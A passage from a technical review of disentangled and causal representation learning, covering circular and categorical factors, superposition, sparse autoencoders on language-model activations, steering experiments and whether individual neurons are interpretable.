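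$$P(v_1,\dots,v_K)=\prod_i P(v_i\mid \text{causes of }v_i).$$

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) points out that independent factors are the special case in which no factor causes another. Forks and knives fall outside that case because they tend to appear together, but the paper argues that a code should still represent them separately. According to *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026), changing one latent in a causal code should change one causal factor and, through it, the factors that depend on it. For example, if a disc's position affects its colour, changing the position latent should also change the colour, but changing the colour latent should not change the position.

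The difficulty is again identifiability. Ong, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders*, developed an autoencoder that learns such equations without labels and pushes the noise terms, instead of the latents, towards independence. It did better than earlier methods on simulated pendulums, where the angle of the pendulum affects its shadow, and on more realistic scenes. But they proved that it isn't guaranteed to recover the true factors. For example, a code could store $p$ and $n$ instead of $p$ and $h$. These latents would be independent, so the code would satisfy the objective without any causal link between them.

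Most guarantees therefore need data from interventions or changing conditions. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reviews a 2023 result by Squires and colleagues that, for linear models, one perfect intervention on each factor is enough to identify the factors and, in the worst case, necessary. A perfect intervention cuts a factor off from its usual causes. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) allows nonlinear renderers and interventions on several factors at once. It recovers the whole causal graph, but a latent may mix a factor with some of that factor's causes, so the result falls short of one concept per latent.

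A simple physical test shows how far practice lags behind these theorems. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) used a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarisers in between. The five factors were the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two polarisers. The researchers controlled all five, so they could impose the causal relationships that each method assumed.

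None of the three methods tested consistently recovered the factors. The first, which compares data from different interventions, had an MCC of 0.89 on images from a noise-free simulator but only 0.29 on real ones, probably because it was sensitive to noise in the light and the camera. The second, which looks for what two kinds of measurement have in common, found the light's colour but not the polariser angles, even when one of the measurements was an almost exact reading of the angle. The third, which uses sequences with a record of every intervention, failed on both real and simulated data. A network trained with labels could recover all five factors from the camera images, so the images contained the necessary information.

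## Does every concept fit into one dimension?

Some concepts don't fit into a single latent dimension, even if the factors vary independently and training goes perfectly. The cause can be the concept's shape, how people choose to describe a scene, or the number of concepts.

### Factors that run in a circle

So far, the disc's colour has ranged from red through purple to blue, a line with two ends. If the colours also continued from blue through green and yellow back to red, they would form a circle. The values of a latent form a line, and no continuous one-to-one map takes a circle into a line. To see why, let $f(\theta)$ be the latent's value for the hue at angle $\theta$, and compare each hue with the opposite one:

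$$g(\theta)=f(\theta)-f(\theta+180^\circ).$$

Rotating both hues by half a turn swaps them, so $g$ changes sign. A continuous function that changes sign passes through zero, so at least one pair of opposite hues must share a value.

Hue is circular, so an encoder with one latent for hue has to cut the circle somewhere, which gives two nearly identical hues values at opposite ends of the range. Encoding the hue angle $\theta$ as two latents, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, avoids the cut, but neither latent represents hue by itself.

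Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, trained a β-VAE with four latents on 100,000 images of an object that varied only in hue and size. Two latents encoded hue, with normalised mutual information of 0.67 and 0.58. Moving the first latent from end to end always changed the object from green-cyan to red-magenta. The colours in between were yellow and orange for some starting images and blue and purple for others, so one value of the latent corresponded to hues on both sides of the colour circle. The compactness score, InfoC, stayed around 0.6 for every β from 0.3 to 15, which suggests that tuning β could not make the model encode hue in a single latent. The modularity score, InfoM, was above 0.9 over the same range because both latents encoded almost nothing but hue.

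The FactoMap model stores example images on a grid and encodes each new image as the grid position of the closest example. When one axis of the grid closed into a ring, that axis captured hue with a normalised mutual information of 0.89. A cone-shaped grid worked better than a cylinder, because recolouring a large object changes more pixels than recolouring a small one. However, the user has to supply the grid's shape in advance, and the tests covered only two factors at a time.

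Even a latent with the right shape can be hard to train. In *Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them*, Esmaeili, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a VAE whose encoder outputs a point in the plane, which the model then projects onto a circle. They trained it on pictures of an L-shaped piece at every angle. In one of the three runs they show, the codes formed a circle in the right order. In the other two, the points in the plane formed a figure 8, and the projection broke the circle apart. They prove that continuous training can't turn the figure 8 into a circle unless different angles share a code along the way. Real training moves in small jumps, so it can escape, but this may take a long time. Letting the encoder output a distribution with several peaks made success more likely.

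Tonnaer points out that the standard unsupervised methods assume one-dimensional factors. Two independent rotations need at least four latents for each to have its own subspace.

### Orientation in dSprites

The orientation factor in dSprites covers a full turn, so it is circular. It is also ambiguous for some shapes, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after half a turn, while a heart looks the same only after a full turn. No encoder can recover the recorded angle of a square or an ellipse from its image alone.

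Researchers often work around rotation. *DAReN* (2021) leaves it out, and Zheng and colleagues restricted it to a quarter turn when they tested DSReg. Even then, a linear readout of the starting code explained only about 53% of the variance in the factors. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so for squares the restricted range still forms a full circle.

Models that do learn orientation tend to spread it across more than one dimension. In a test from *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022), changing a shape's horizontal or vertical position moved one dimension of the reduced code, whereas changing its orientation moved two. Gupta and colleagues tested a β-VAE that scored well on dSprites as a whole, with an InfoC of at least 0.82. When they varied only scale and orientation, a single latent was active, and it encoded scale. The explicitness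 score for this pair was 0.51, about what a code would get if one factor were perfectly readable and the other unreadable. They used only 240 images for this test and treat it as qualitative evidence.

Symmetry causes a problem even when two latents are reserved for the angle. In *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021) consider an equilateral triangle with a tiny dent in one corner. Turning it by 120° gives almost the same image, but the latents for the angle must move a third of the way around a circle. A tiny change in the image therefore causes a large jump in the code, and the same happens near every symmetrical image. They prove that no continuous encoder can give such a transformation its own subspace for all possible images.

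The proof covers all possible images, but a dataset may contain few that are nearly symmetrical. In experiments by Bouchacourt and colleagues, a VAE, a β-VAE and an AnnealedVAE mostly encoded rotation in one latent when every image showed a handwritten 4. With all ten digits, rotation spread over many latents and did not stay within any small subspace. They then trained an autoencoder that received the true angle between two images and could represent it with only two latents. It worked for some digits but failed for others. On a set of 2,000 simple shapes, it often replaced the shape with a different, more typical one. They acknowledge that a larger model with more training might do better in practice.

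### Categories and fine-grained values

The shapes in dSprites have no natural order. One latent can store them, for example with −1 for a square, 0 for an ellipse and 1 for a heart, but this arbitrarily places the ellipse between the other two. A single threshold can pick out the squares or the hearts but not the ellipses. The decoder also outputs an image for the values in between, although the data contain no shape that is half square and half ellipse.

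Putting the categories at equal distances removes the arbitrary order, but it takes more latents. Three categories fit on the corners of an equilateral triangle, which needs two dimensions, and $K$ categories need $K-1$. Another option is one latent per category, such as a latent that is 1 for hearts and 0 otherwise. Each of these latents arguably carries one concept, but a metric that treats shape as one factor would still give the code a low compactness score.

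*Learning disentangled representations via product manifold projection* (2021) gives each factor a subspace with several dimensions. On Shapes3D, the codes in each subspace formed clusters, almost always as many as the factor had values. On scans of human bodies, whose factors don't reduce to one dimension each, larger subspaces lowered the reconstruction error without worsening disentanglement.

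Factors with many values cause a different problem for quantised codes. In Hsu and colleagues' autoencoder, each latent can take ten values, but each robot joint in MPI3D has 40 positions. Two latents can share the work like the digits of a number, with one storing the tens and the other the units. Both are pure, so the code is modular. But if all 40 positions are equally common, the normalised mutual information is

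$$\frac{\ln 4}{\ln 40}\approx0.38\quad\text{for the tens},\qquad \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 40}\approx0.62\quad\text{for the units},$$

so the joint's contribution to MIG is only about 0.25. Moving the units latent through its range sweeps the arm over a short stretch, and moving the tens latent makes it leap. Allowing more values per latent would avoid the split, but it weakens the restriction that makes quantisation useful, as the tests of Tripod showed.

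### Which description counts?

Take again the ball on a field, whose place one can give as coordinates $x$ and $y$ or as a distance $r$ and an angle $\theta$ from a fixed point, where

$$x=r\cos\theta,\qquad y=r\sin\theta.$$

A code that stores a point as $r$ and $\theta$ holds the same information as one that stores $x$ and $y$, but which code is entangled depends on the labels. If the labels are $x$ and $y$, the code with $r$ and $\theta$ is entangled, because a change in the distance $r$ usually changes both coordinates. The reverse is true if the labels are $r$ and $\theta$.

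Simon and colleagues argue that some factors are privileged, because the word "factor" would have no meaning if every re-description were equally good. They require factors to have orthogonal effects on the image and to occur in a full range of combinations. These requirements favour $x$ and $y$ on a rectangular field.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offer some different support in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They observe that "cat" and "car" seem to be genuine features of images, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" do not, and that the same features form reliably in different networks.

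However, the privileged description can change with the data. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a round field, $r$ and $\theta$ are independent and $x$ and $y$ are not. Distance and angle can also take every combination, except at the centre, where the angle is undefined. But a person's concept of position doesn't change with the field's shape. The angle is also circular, so the privileged description on a round field contains a factor that doesn't fit into one latent.

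People also choose descriptions to suit a purpose. Someone marking out the field needs $x$ and $y$, while someone aiming at the ball needs its distance and direction. Duan and colleagues pointed out that colour has the same ambiguity.

The ambiguity is greatest within a group of related properties, such as the two coordinates of a position. A latent that mixes the ball's position with its colour would count as entangled under any of these descriptions.

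### More concepts than latents

If a dataset has more concepts than the code has latents, some concepts must share or go unrecorded. Elhage and colleagues studied how networks share. They call a code that stores more features than it has dimensions, in overlapping directions, a superposition. Their toy model receives a list of features $x$, compresses it and tries to rebuild it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b).$$

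The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ is a list of learned constants.

Suppose there are three equally important features, each either 0 (absent) or 1 (active), and only two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues find that the best arrangement for rare features is an equilateral triangle, with the three directions 120° apart. Any two directions of length 1 then have a product of −0.5, so with $b=0$ the model gives these results:

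| Active features | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| first and second | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| all three | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 3 |

The decoder reconstructs a feature perfectly when it is active alone, because ReLU removes the interference with the other two. Errors occur only when features are active together. If each is active in 1% of images, independently of the others, the average error is about 0.00015. A code that gives the first two features a latent each and ignores the third has an average error of about 0.01, which is about 65 times as large. The triangle loses its advantage once each feature is active in more than a third of the images.

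With the first feature along the first axis, the latents of the triangle code are

$$z_1=x_1-\tfrac12x_2-\tfrac12x_3,\qquad z_2\approx0.87\,(x_2-x_3).$$

Rotating the sum-and-difference code separates position from colour, but rotating the three-feature code can't disentangle it, because three directions can't all line up with two axes. Elhage and colleagues calculate that each of the three features has two-thirds of a dimension.

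In one experiment, models with two dimensions had to represent five features of varying importance. When the features were always active, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes a partial phase, in which directions overlap but the model drops some features, from a full phase, in which it represents them all. Models can also merge correlated features. If a model has room for only one of two, it stores their sum and loses their difference.

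Elhage and colleagues suggest that superposition may be a major reason why disentanglement is difficult. Real images may depend on many rare details that matter only in total, as well as on the few important factors that researchers often assume explain the data. Superposition can't explain the failures on dSprites or Shapes3D, where models usually have more latents than there are factors and every factor is present in every image. It is a more plausible explanation for failures on photographs. In Chen and colleagues' model of celebrity faces, for example, moustaches shared a latent with glasses, though nobody has shown that superposition was the cause. One response is to let concepts share latents and then look for the separate features with a sparse autoencoder, which has many more latents.

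### Codes without separate slots

Other researchers have dropped the requirement that each factor have its own latent. Bouchacourt and colleagues let a transformation act on the whole code, so that turning an image by one step corresponds to multiplying its code by a fixed matrix. They show that even a linear autoencoder can do this for rotations in fixed steps and for shifts that wrap around at the edges, so the jumps near symmetrical images disappear. A user can rotate an image by applying the matrix to its code, but no single latent gives the image's angle.

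Weak disentanglement uses regions of the code instead of directions. In *Leveraging Relational Information for Learning Weakly Disentangled Representations*, Valenti and Bacciu (2022) assign one region to each combination of factor values, such as "heart, top left". They use labelled images to locate the regions and train a second network to move a code from one region to another. This suits categories, since regions need no order. But the number of regions is the product of the number of values each factor can take, so it grows quickly as factors are added.

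Their follow-up, *Modular Representations for Weak Disentanglement* (Valenti and Bacciu, 2022), gives each factor its own block of eight latents, with one region per value. The number of regions is then the sum of the number of values each factor has, instead of the product. On a version of dSprites with 1,080 combinations, the new model made the requested change correctly 69% of the time with 1,000 labelled images, while the old one did so 49% of the time with 10,800. The new model also had a MIG of 0.97 on dSprites, but Valenti and Bacciu converted the codes into factor values before computing the score. The score therefore shows that the regions are easy to identify, but it shows little about single latents. They leave continuous factors to future work.

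Soft TPR, from 2024, spreads every factor over the whole code but keeps a known way to separate them. Sun, Pagnucco and Song, in *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products*, build on the tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky introduced in 1990. Each type of factor has a vector $r_i$, called a role, and each value has a vector $f_i$, called a filler. The code is the sum of their products:

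$$\psi=\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i.$$

For the disc, suppose position has the role (1, 1), colour has the role (1, −1), and their fillers are the numbers $p$ and $h$. The code is then $(p+h,\;p-h)$, the sum-and-difference code. Half the sum of its two coordinates is $p$, and half their difference is $h$. In general, we can recover each filler with a suitable vector $u_i$, provided that no role is a weighted sum of the others.

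The encoder only has to come close to this exact form, hence "soft". During training, the model works as follows:

1. Encode the image, and use the vectors $u_i$ to extract an approximate filler for each role.
2. Replace each approximate filler with the nearest one from a learned list.
3. Rebuild the exact code from these fillers and decode it.
4. Penalise the distance between the encoder's output and the exact code.

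The model also trains on pairs of images that differ in one factor, with each pair labeled by that factor. On MPI3D, its DCI score was 0.83, compared with 0.36 for the best other method with similar information. On Shapes3D, it scored 0.93, slightly below the 0.96 scored by a modified version of Locatello and colleagues' method for image pairs. Sun and colleagues computed these scores after converting each code to its exact form, so the scores don't describe the encoder's raw output.

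Sun and colleagues argue that separate slots suit neural networks poorly, because each factor can use only a small part of the code and noise in one latent can ruin that factor's representation. Their ablations offer some support. Making the code less distributed lowered the MPI3D score from 0.83 to 0.70, and forcing the encoder to match the exact form lowered it to 0.60. With 100 labelled images from MPI3D, a model predicting the factors from the raw codes reached an $R^2$ of 0.49, against 0.21 for the next best method.

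Individual latents in a Soft TPR mix several factors. But the roles are fixed before training, so the user already knows the slanted directions that Saha and colleagues had to find with labelled data. Applying the vectors $u_i$ recovers a separate block of numbers for each factor, though not a single number.

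## Do sparse autoencoders give language models one concept per dimension?

Each layer of a language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A single number may reflect many concepts, because a network can store them in superposition, along overlapping directions. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate these concepts. Unlike earlier autoencoders designed for disentanglement, an SAE has more latents than input dimensions, activates only a few latents at a time, and learns from the activations of a trained network instead of from raw data.

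A typical SAE might expand 768 activations into 4,096 latents, of which 40 are active for any one token (a word or part of a word). In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained much larger SAEs, with up to 34 million latents, on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Some latents responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, and adjusting them could change the model's behaviour.

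### A wider code with few active latents

The encoder and the decoder usually have one layer each. For a list of activations $x$, a standard SAE computes

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Ex+b_E),\qquad \hat x=Dz+b_D.$$

Each column of $D$ is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction, and the full set of directions is called the dictionary. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j|z_j|.$$

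The second term, the L1 penalty, adds to the loss for every active latent, so training pushes the SAE to reconstruct each list of activations from only a few latents.

A Top-K SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest values. Suppose the encoder computes 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.3. A ReLU SAE turns these into 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, with a penalty of $1.4\lambda$. A Top-K SAE with $K=2$ keeps 0.9 and 0.4 and sets the other two to 0.

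A sparsity penalty can select the right axes when reconstruction alone can't. In the triangle code from the previous section, three features share two dimensions, and their directions add up to zero. An SAE with one latent for each direction can therefore encode the first feature as (1, 0, 0) or (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) with the same reconstruction. The values add up to 1 in the first encoding and 2.5 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the first, in which only the true feature is active.

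More generally, suppose that at most $k$ features are active at once, and that no weighted sum of $2k$ or fewer feature directions cancels out. Then no two different lists of feature values produce the same activations. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves that if a task has this property, so does the best possible classifier for it, provided the classifier has enough dimensions. The features can then be recovered in principle, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training an SAE will find them.

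### A test with four labelled concepts

Nobody has a full list of the concepts in a language model, so it is hard to check an SAE against the truth. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, got around this by generating sentences from a set of grammar rules, which let them label every sentence for four concepts:

- **Voice:** active or passive.
- **Tense:** present or past.
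- **Sentiment:** positive, neutral or negative.
- **Domain:** news, science, fantasy or other.

They generated 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing, and could make two concept values, such as science and positive sentiment, correlated. They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained SAEs on the activations. Besides ReLU and Top-K SAEs, they tested SpADE, which allows for more irregularly shaped concepts, and the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), which learns from the differences between two sentences' activations. They also tested public SAEs that other researchers had trained on ordinary text.

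Linear classifiers trained with labels matched the concepts better than any SAE until the correlation in the training data reached 0.9. Among the SAEs, the Top-K and SSAE versions generally had the highest mean correlation coefficients, but these were far from perfect.

This was because the codes were modular but not compact. Every type of SAE had high DCI scores for disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness but a low score for completeness, because each concept was spread over many latents, a problem known as feature splitting. An SAE might, for example, have one latent for "remarkable" and another for "pleasant", but none for positive sentiment as a whole.

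To count the latents per concept, Mueller and colleagues trained classifiers that could use only a limited number of latents. Performance levelled off at about ten latents for most of the SAEs, but was still rising at 50 for ReLU SAEs.

The high disentanglement scores warrant some caution, because extra latents alone can raise DCI disentanglement, and an SAE has far more latents than this test has concepts. The raw activations scored lower, but they also have fewer dimensions, so the comparison doesn't rule out this effect.

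### What happens when one latent is changed

If a latent responds only to science, increasing it should make the model's output more scientific and leave everything else alone. Mueller and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. For each concept value, find the latent whose activity correlates with it most strongly.
2. Set that latent to five times its highest value in the training data.
3. Decode the result and add back the SAE's original reconstruction error, so that only the change to the latent can affect the model.
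4. Run the remaining layers, and use a classifier on the final layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept value have changed.

Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the change in value $j$ after steering the latent for value $i$. The selectivity of that latent is

$$\frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j|\Delta_{ij}|},$$

where the sum covers only the values of the other three concepts. A second score, independence, divides by $\sum_j|\Delta_{ji}|$ instead, the total effect that the other concepts' latents have on value $i$.

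Both scores are ratios with no upper limit. A selectivity of 1 means that the side effects add up to as much as the intended effect. The four concepts have 11 values between them, so the sum has seven to nine terms, and a latent that changed every value equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14. These are the averages:

| SAE | Correlation in training data | Pythia, independence | Pythia, selectivity | Gemma, independence | Gemma, selectivity |
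|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Steering raised the intended concept, and every average selectivity was higher than it would be if steering affected all concepts equally. But at a score of 0.29, the side effects add up to more than three times the intended effect. Some concepts did much better than average, with the best selectivity, 1.29, coming from one latent of an SSAE on Pythia. Stronger correlation in the training data had no consistent effect, raising half of the averages and lowering the other half.

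Mueller and colleagues also steered two latents at once. The combined effect matched the sum of each one's separate effect almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00. The latents therefore hardly interacted, even though each affected several concepts.

A small example shows how a latent can be pure and additive without being a separate control. Suppose that science has the direction (1, 0) in activation space and positive sentiment has the direction (0.6, 0.8). If their strengths are $s$ and $m$, the activations are

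$$x_1=s+0.6m,\qquad x_2=0.8m.$$

An encoder can recover both strengths exactly, as $s=x_1-0.75x_2$ and $m=x_2/0.8$, so both latents are pure. Suppose a later layer measures sentiment by projecting the activations onto the sentiment direction. The result is $0.6s+m$, so raising the science latent by 1 raises the measured sentiment by 0.6. Raising both latents by 1 raises it by 1.6, the sum of their separate effects.

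A latent's purity depends on what activates it, while steering depends on how later layers respond to the direction the latent adds, so testing purity can't replace testing steering. Earlier research had found that the latents that best detect a concept are mostly different from those that best control it. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the steering test with latents chosen for their effect on the final layer. The effects were larger but slightly less selective.

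Gentler steering might be more selective, since five times the highest normal value takes the model well outside its usual range. Mueller and colleagues varied the strength only in the test with two latents. The sentences they used were simple and covered only four concepts, none of them continuous. They designed the study to find out when and why steering fails, not to estimate how often it fails in practice.

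One possible remedy is to make the directions more nearly orthogonal. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) proved that, in a linear model like the one above, reducing the overlap between directions lowers the upper bound on unintended effects. They added a penalty on overlap to a Top-K SAE with 65,536 latents, inserted it into Gemma 2 2B and retrained the language model around it. In one maths problem, they replaced the latent for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman and still got the right answer, 624. Across their tests, the penalty made such swaps more isolated without significantly reducing accuracy on maths problems.

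But this method changes the language model, so the resulting latents don't explain how the original model worked. Mueller and colleagues also caution that separate directions may not have separate functions, because one direction can affect several concepts in later layers.

### Do two training runs find the same latents?

If an SAE recovers a network's real features, training it again with a different random seed should recover the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the latents were shared between seeds. They saw the same problem in three language models and with several types of SAE, though ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than Top-K SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. They conclude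 that an SAE is a useful way to break down activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

Two runs can also agree on the dictionary and still use it differently. Imagine a dictionary with directions for east, north and north-east. A point two steps east and one step north is

$$2\times\text{east}+1\times\text{north}\quad\text{or}\quad1\times\text{east}+1.41\times\text{north-east}.$$

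Both descriptions are exact and use two latents, so the training objective of a Top-K SAE with $K=2$ doesn't distinguish between them. An L1 penalty is lower for the second, because its values add up to 2.41 instead of 3. This may partly explain why ReLU SAEs are more consistent.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that some dictionaries allow this kind of ambiguity even when the encoder has to be continuous. They therefore measured separately how well the directions and the sets of active latents agreed between runs. For Top-K SAEs on Pythia-160M, the matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the sets of active latents had an overlap of only 0.40, which is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. With 40 active latents per token, only about 23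 of them match.

They tried three changes, adding them one after another:

- **Negative values:** latents can be negative, so that one latent can represent two opposite directions.
- **Orthogonality penalty:** directions that are likely to be active together should be nearly orthogonal.
- **Multi-step encoder:** the encoder refines its choice of latents over five steps.

The table shows how much the active latents of different runs overlap. The synthetic data were exact sparse sums of 4,096 random directions, and DINOv2 is an image model.

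| SAE | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| with negative values | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| with the orthogonality penalty too | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| with the multi-step encoder too | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

Together, the three changes made the SAE almost perfectly consistent on synthetic data, but less consistent than the plain Top-K version on both real models. Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower consistency on real models to the optimisation, because the multi-step SAE had the lowest reconstruction error of the four on real activations. Another possibility is that real activations aren't sums of a few fixed directions, in which case there may be no single correct dictionary to find.

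Consistency is only a minimum requirement, and latents that are easy to interpret aren't enough either. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that SAEs can yield plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

### Are single neurons cleaner than they seemed?

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because individual neurons each seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In a language model, "neuron" usually means a hidden unit in one of the blocks that process each token separately. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons are understandable after all.

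Cammarata audited neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, treating the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity separately. About 90% of these sides had one main job, often with small offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata traces many of the apparent mixtures to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

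Some of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had seemed too mixed to interpret. After improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for all cars instead of several for different kinds, but these neurons did not combine unrelated concepts. According to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), the essay also reports that SAEs mostly found copies of the network's existing neurons.

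Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and the audit preliminary. The 90% depends on how much weak activity one counts and what one regards as a single job. In tests of disentanglement, researchers fix the list of factors before they look at the code, whereas here the auditor decides whether a neuron represents one concept after seeing what it responds to. For example, a neuron that responded to both cats and cars was classed as a detector for a V shape they share. That description may well be right, but the freedom to choose it makes a high score easier to get. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch.

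In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical follow-up that relied less on judgement, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) traced which earlier neurons activate a given neuron in the larger model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some had several unrelated roles. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text seldom resembles the passages that activate a particular neuron.

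Tigges and colleagues also found that setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested this on 23 open models, with the same 2.9% limit on the increase in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose about twentyfold. Explaining one prediction of a large model can therefore involve a great many neurons, even if each one is simple.

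*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) looks at what neurons contribute instead of what activates them. Each neuron multiplies its activity by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream, a running total that the layers pass along. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B was active both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. These triggers look unrelated, but the neuron contributes the word "John" in both cases.

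In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a narrower result than one concept per neuron, because a neuron could still represent different concepts at different times.

These findings conflict less with the SAE results than they seem to. Mueller and colleagues also compared their SAEs with "neurons", but they meant the individual numbers in the residual stream. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would barely change the model's output, so the stream's axes have little special meaning. The activation function acts on each hidden unit separately, so hidden units can line up with concepts even when each number in the residual stream mixes several.

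Zhou and Klindt prove that each neuron in a classifier carries exactly one feature if, among other conditions, there are as many neurons as features, activity can't be negative, and training favours low activity. Neuron activity in Qwen and Llama can be negative, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to these models.

Clean neurons would also be convenient because they need no second network. A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

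But even when each neuron represents only one concept, several neurons can represent the same one. In Shone and Dunlap's first study, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, even though most of those neurons represented related concepts. Mueller and colleagues found the same combination in SAEs, where the latents were fairly pure but each concept had about ten of them.
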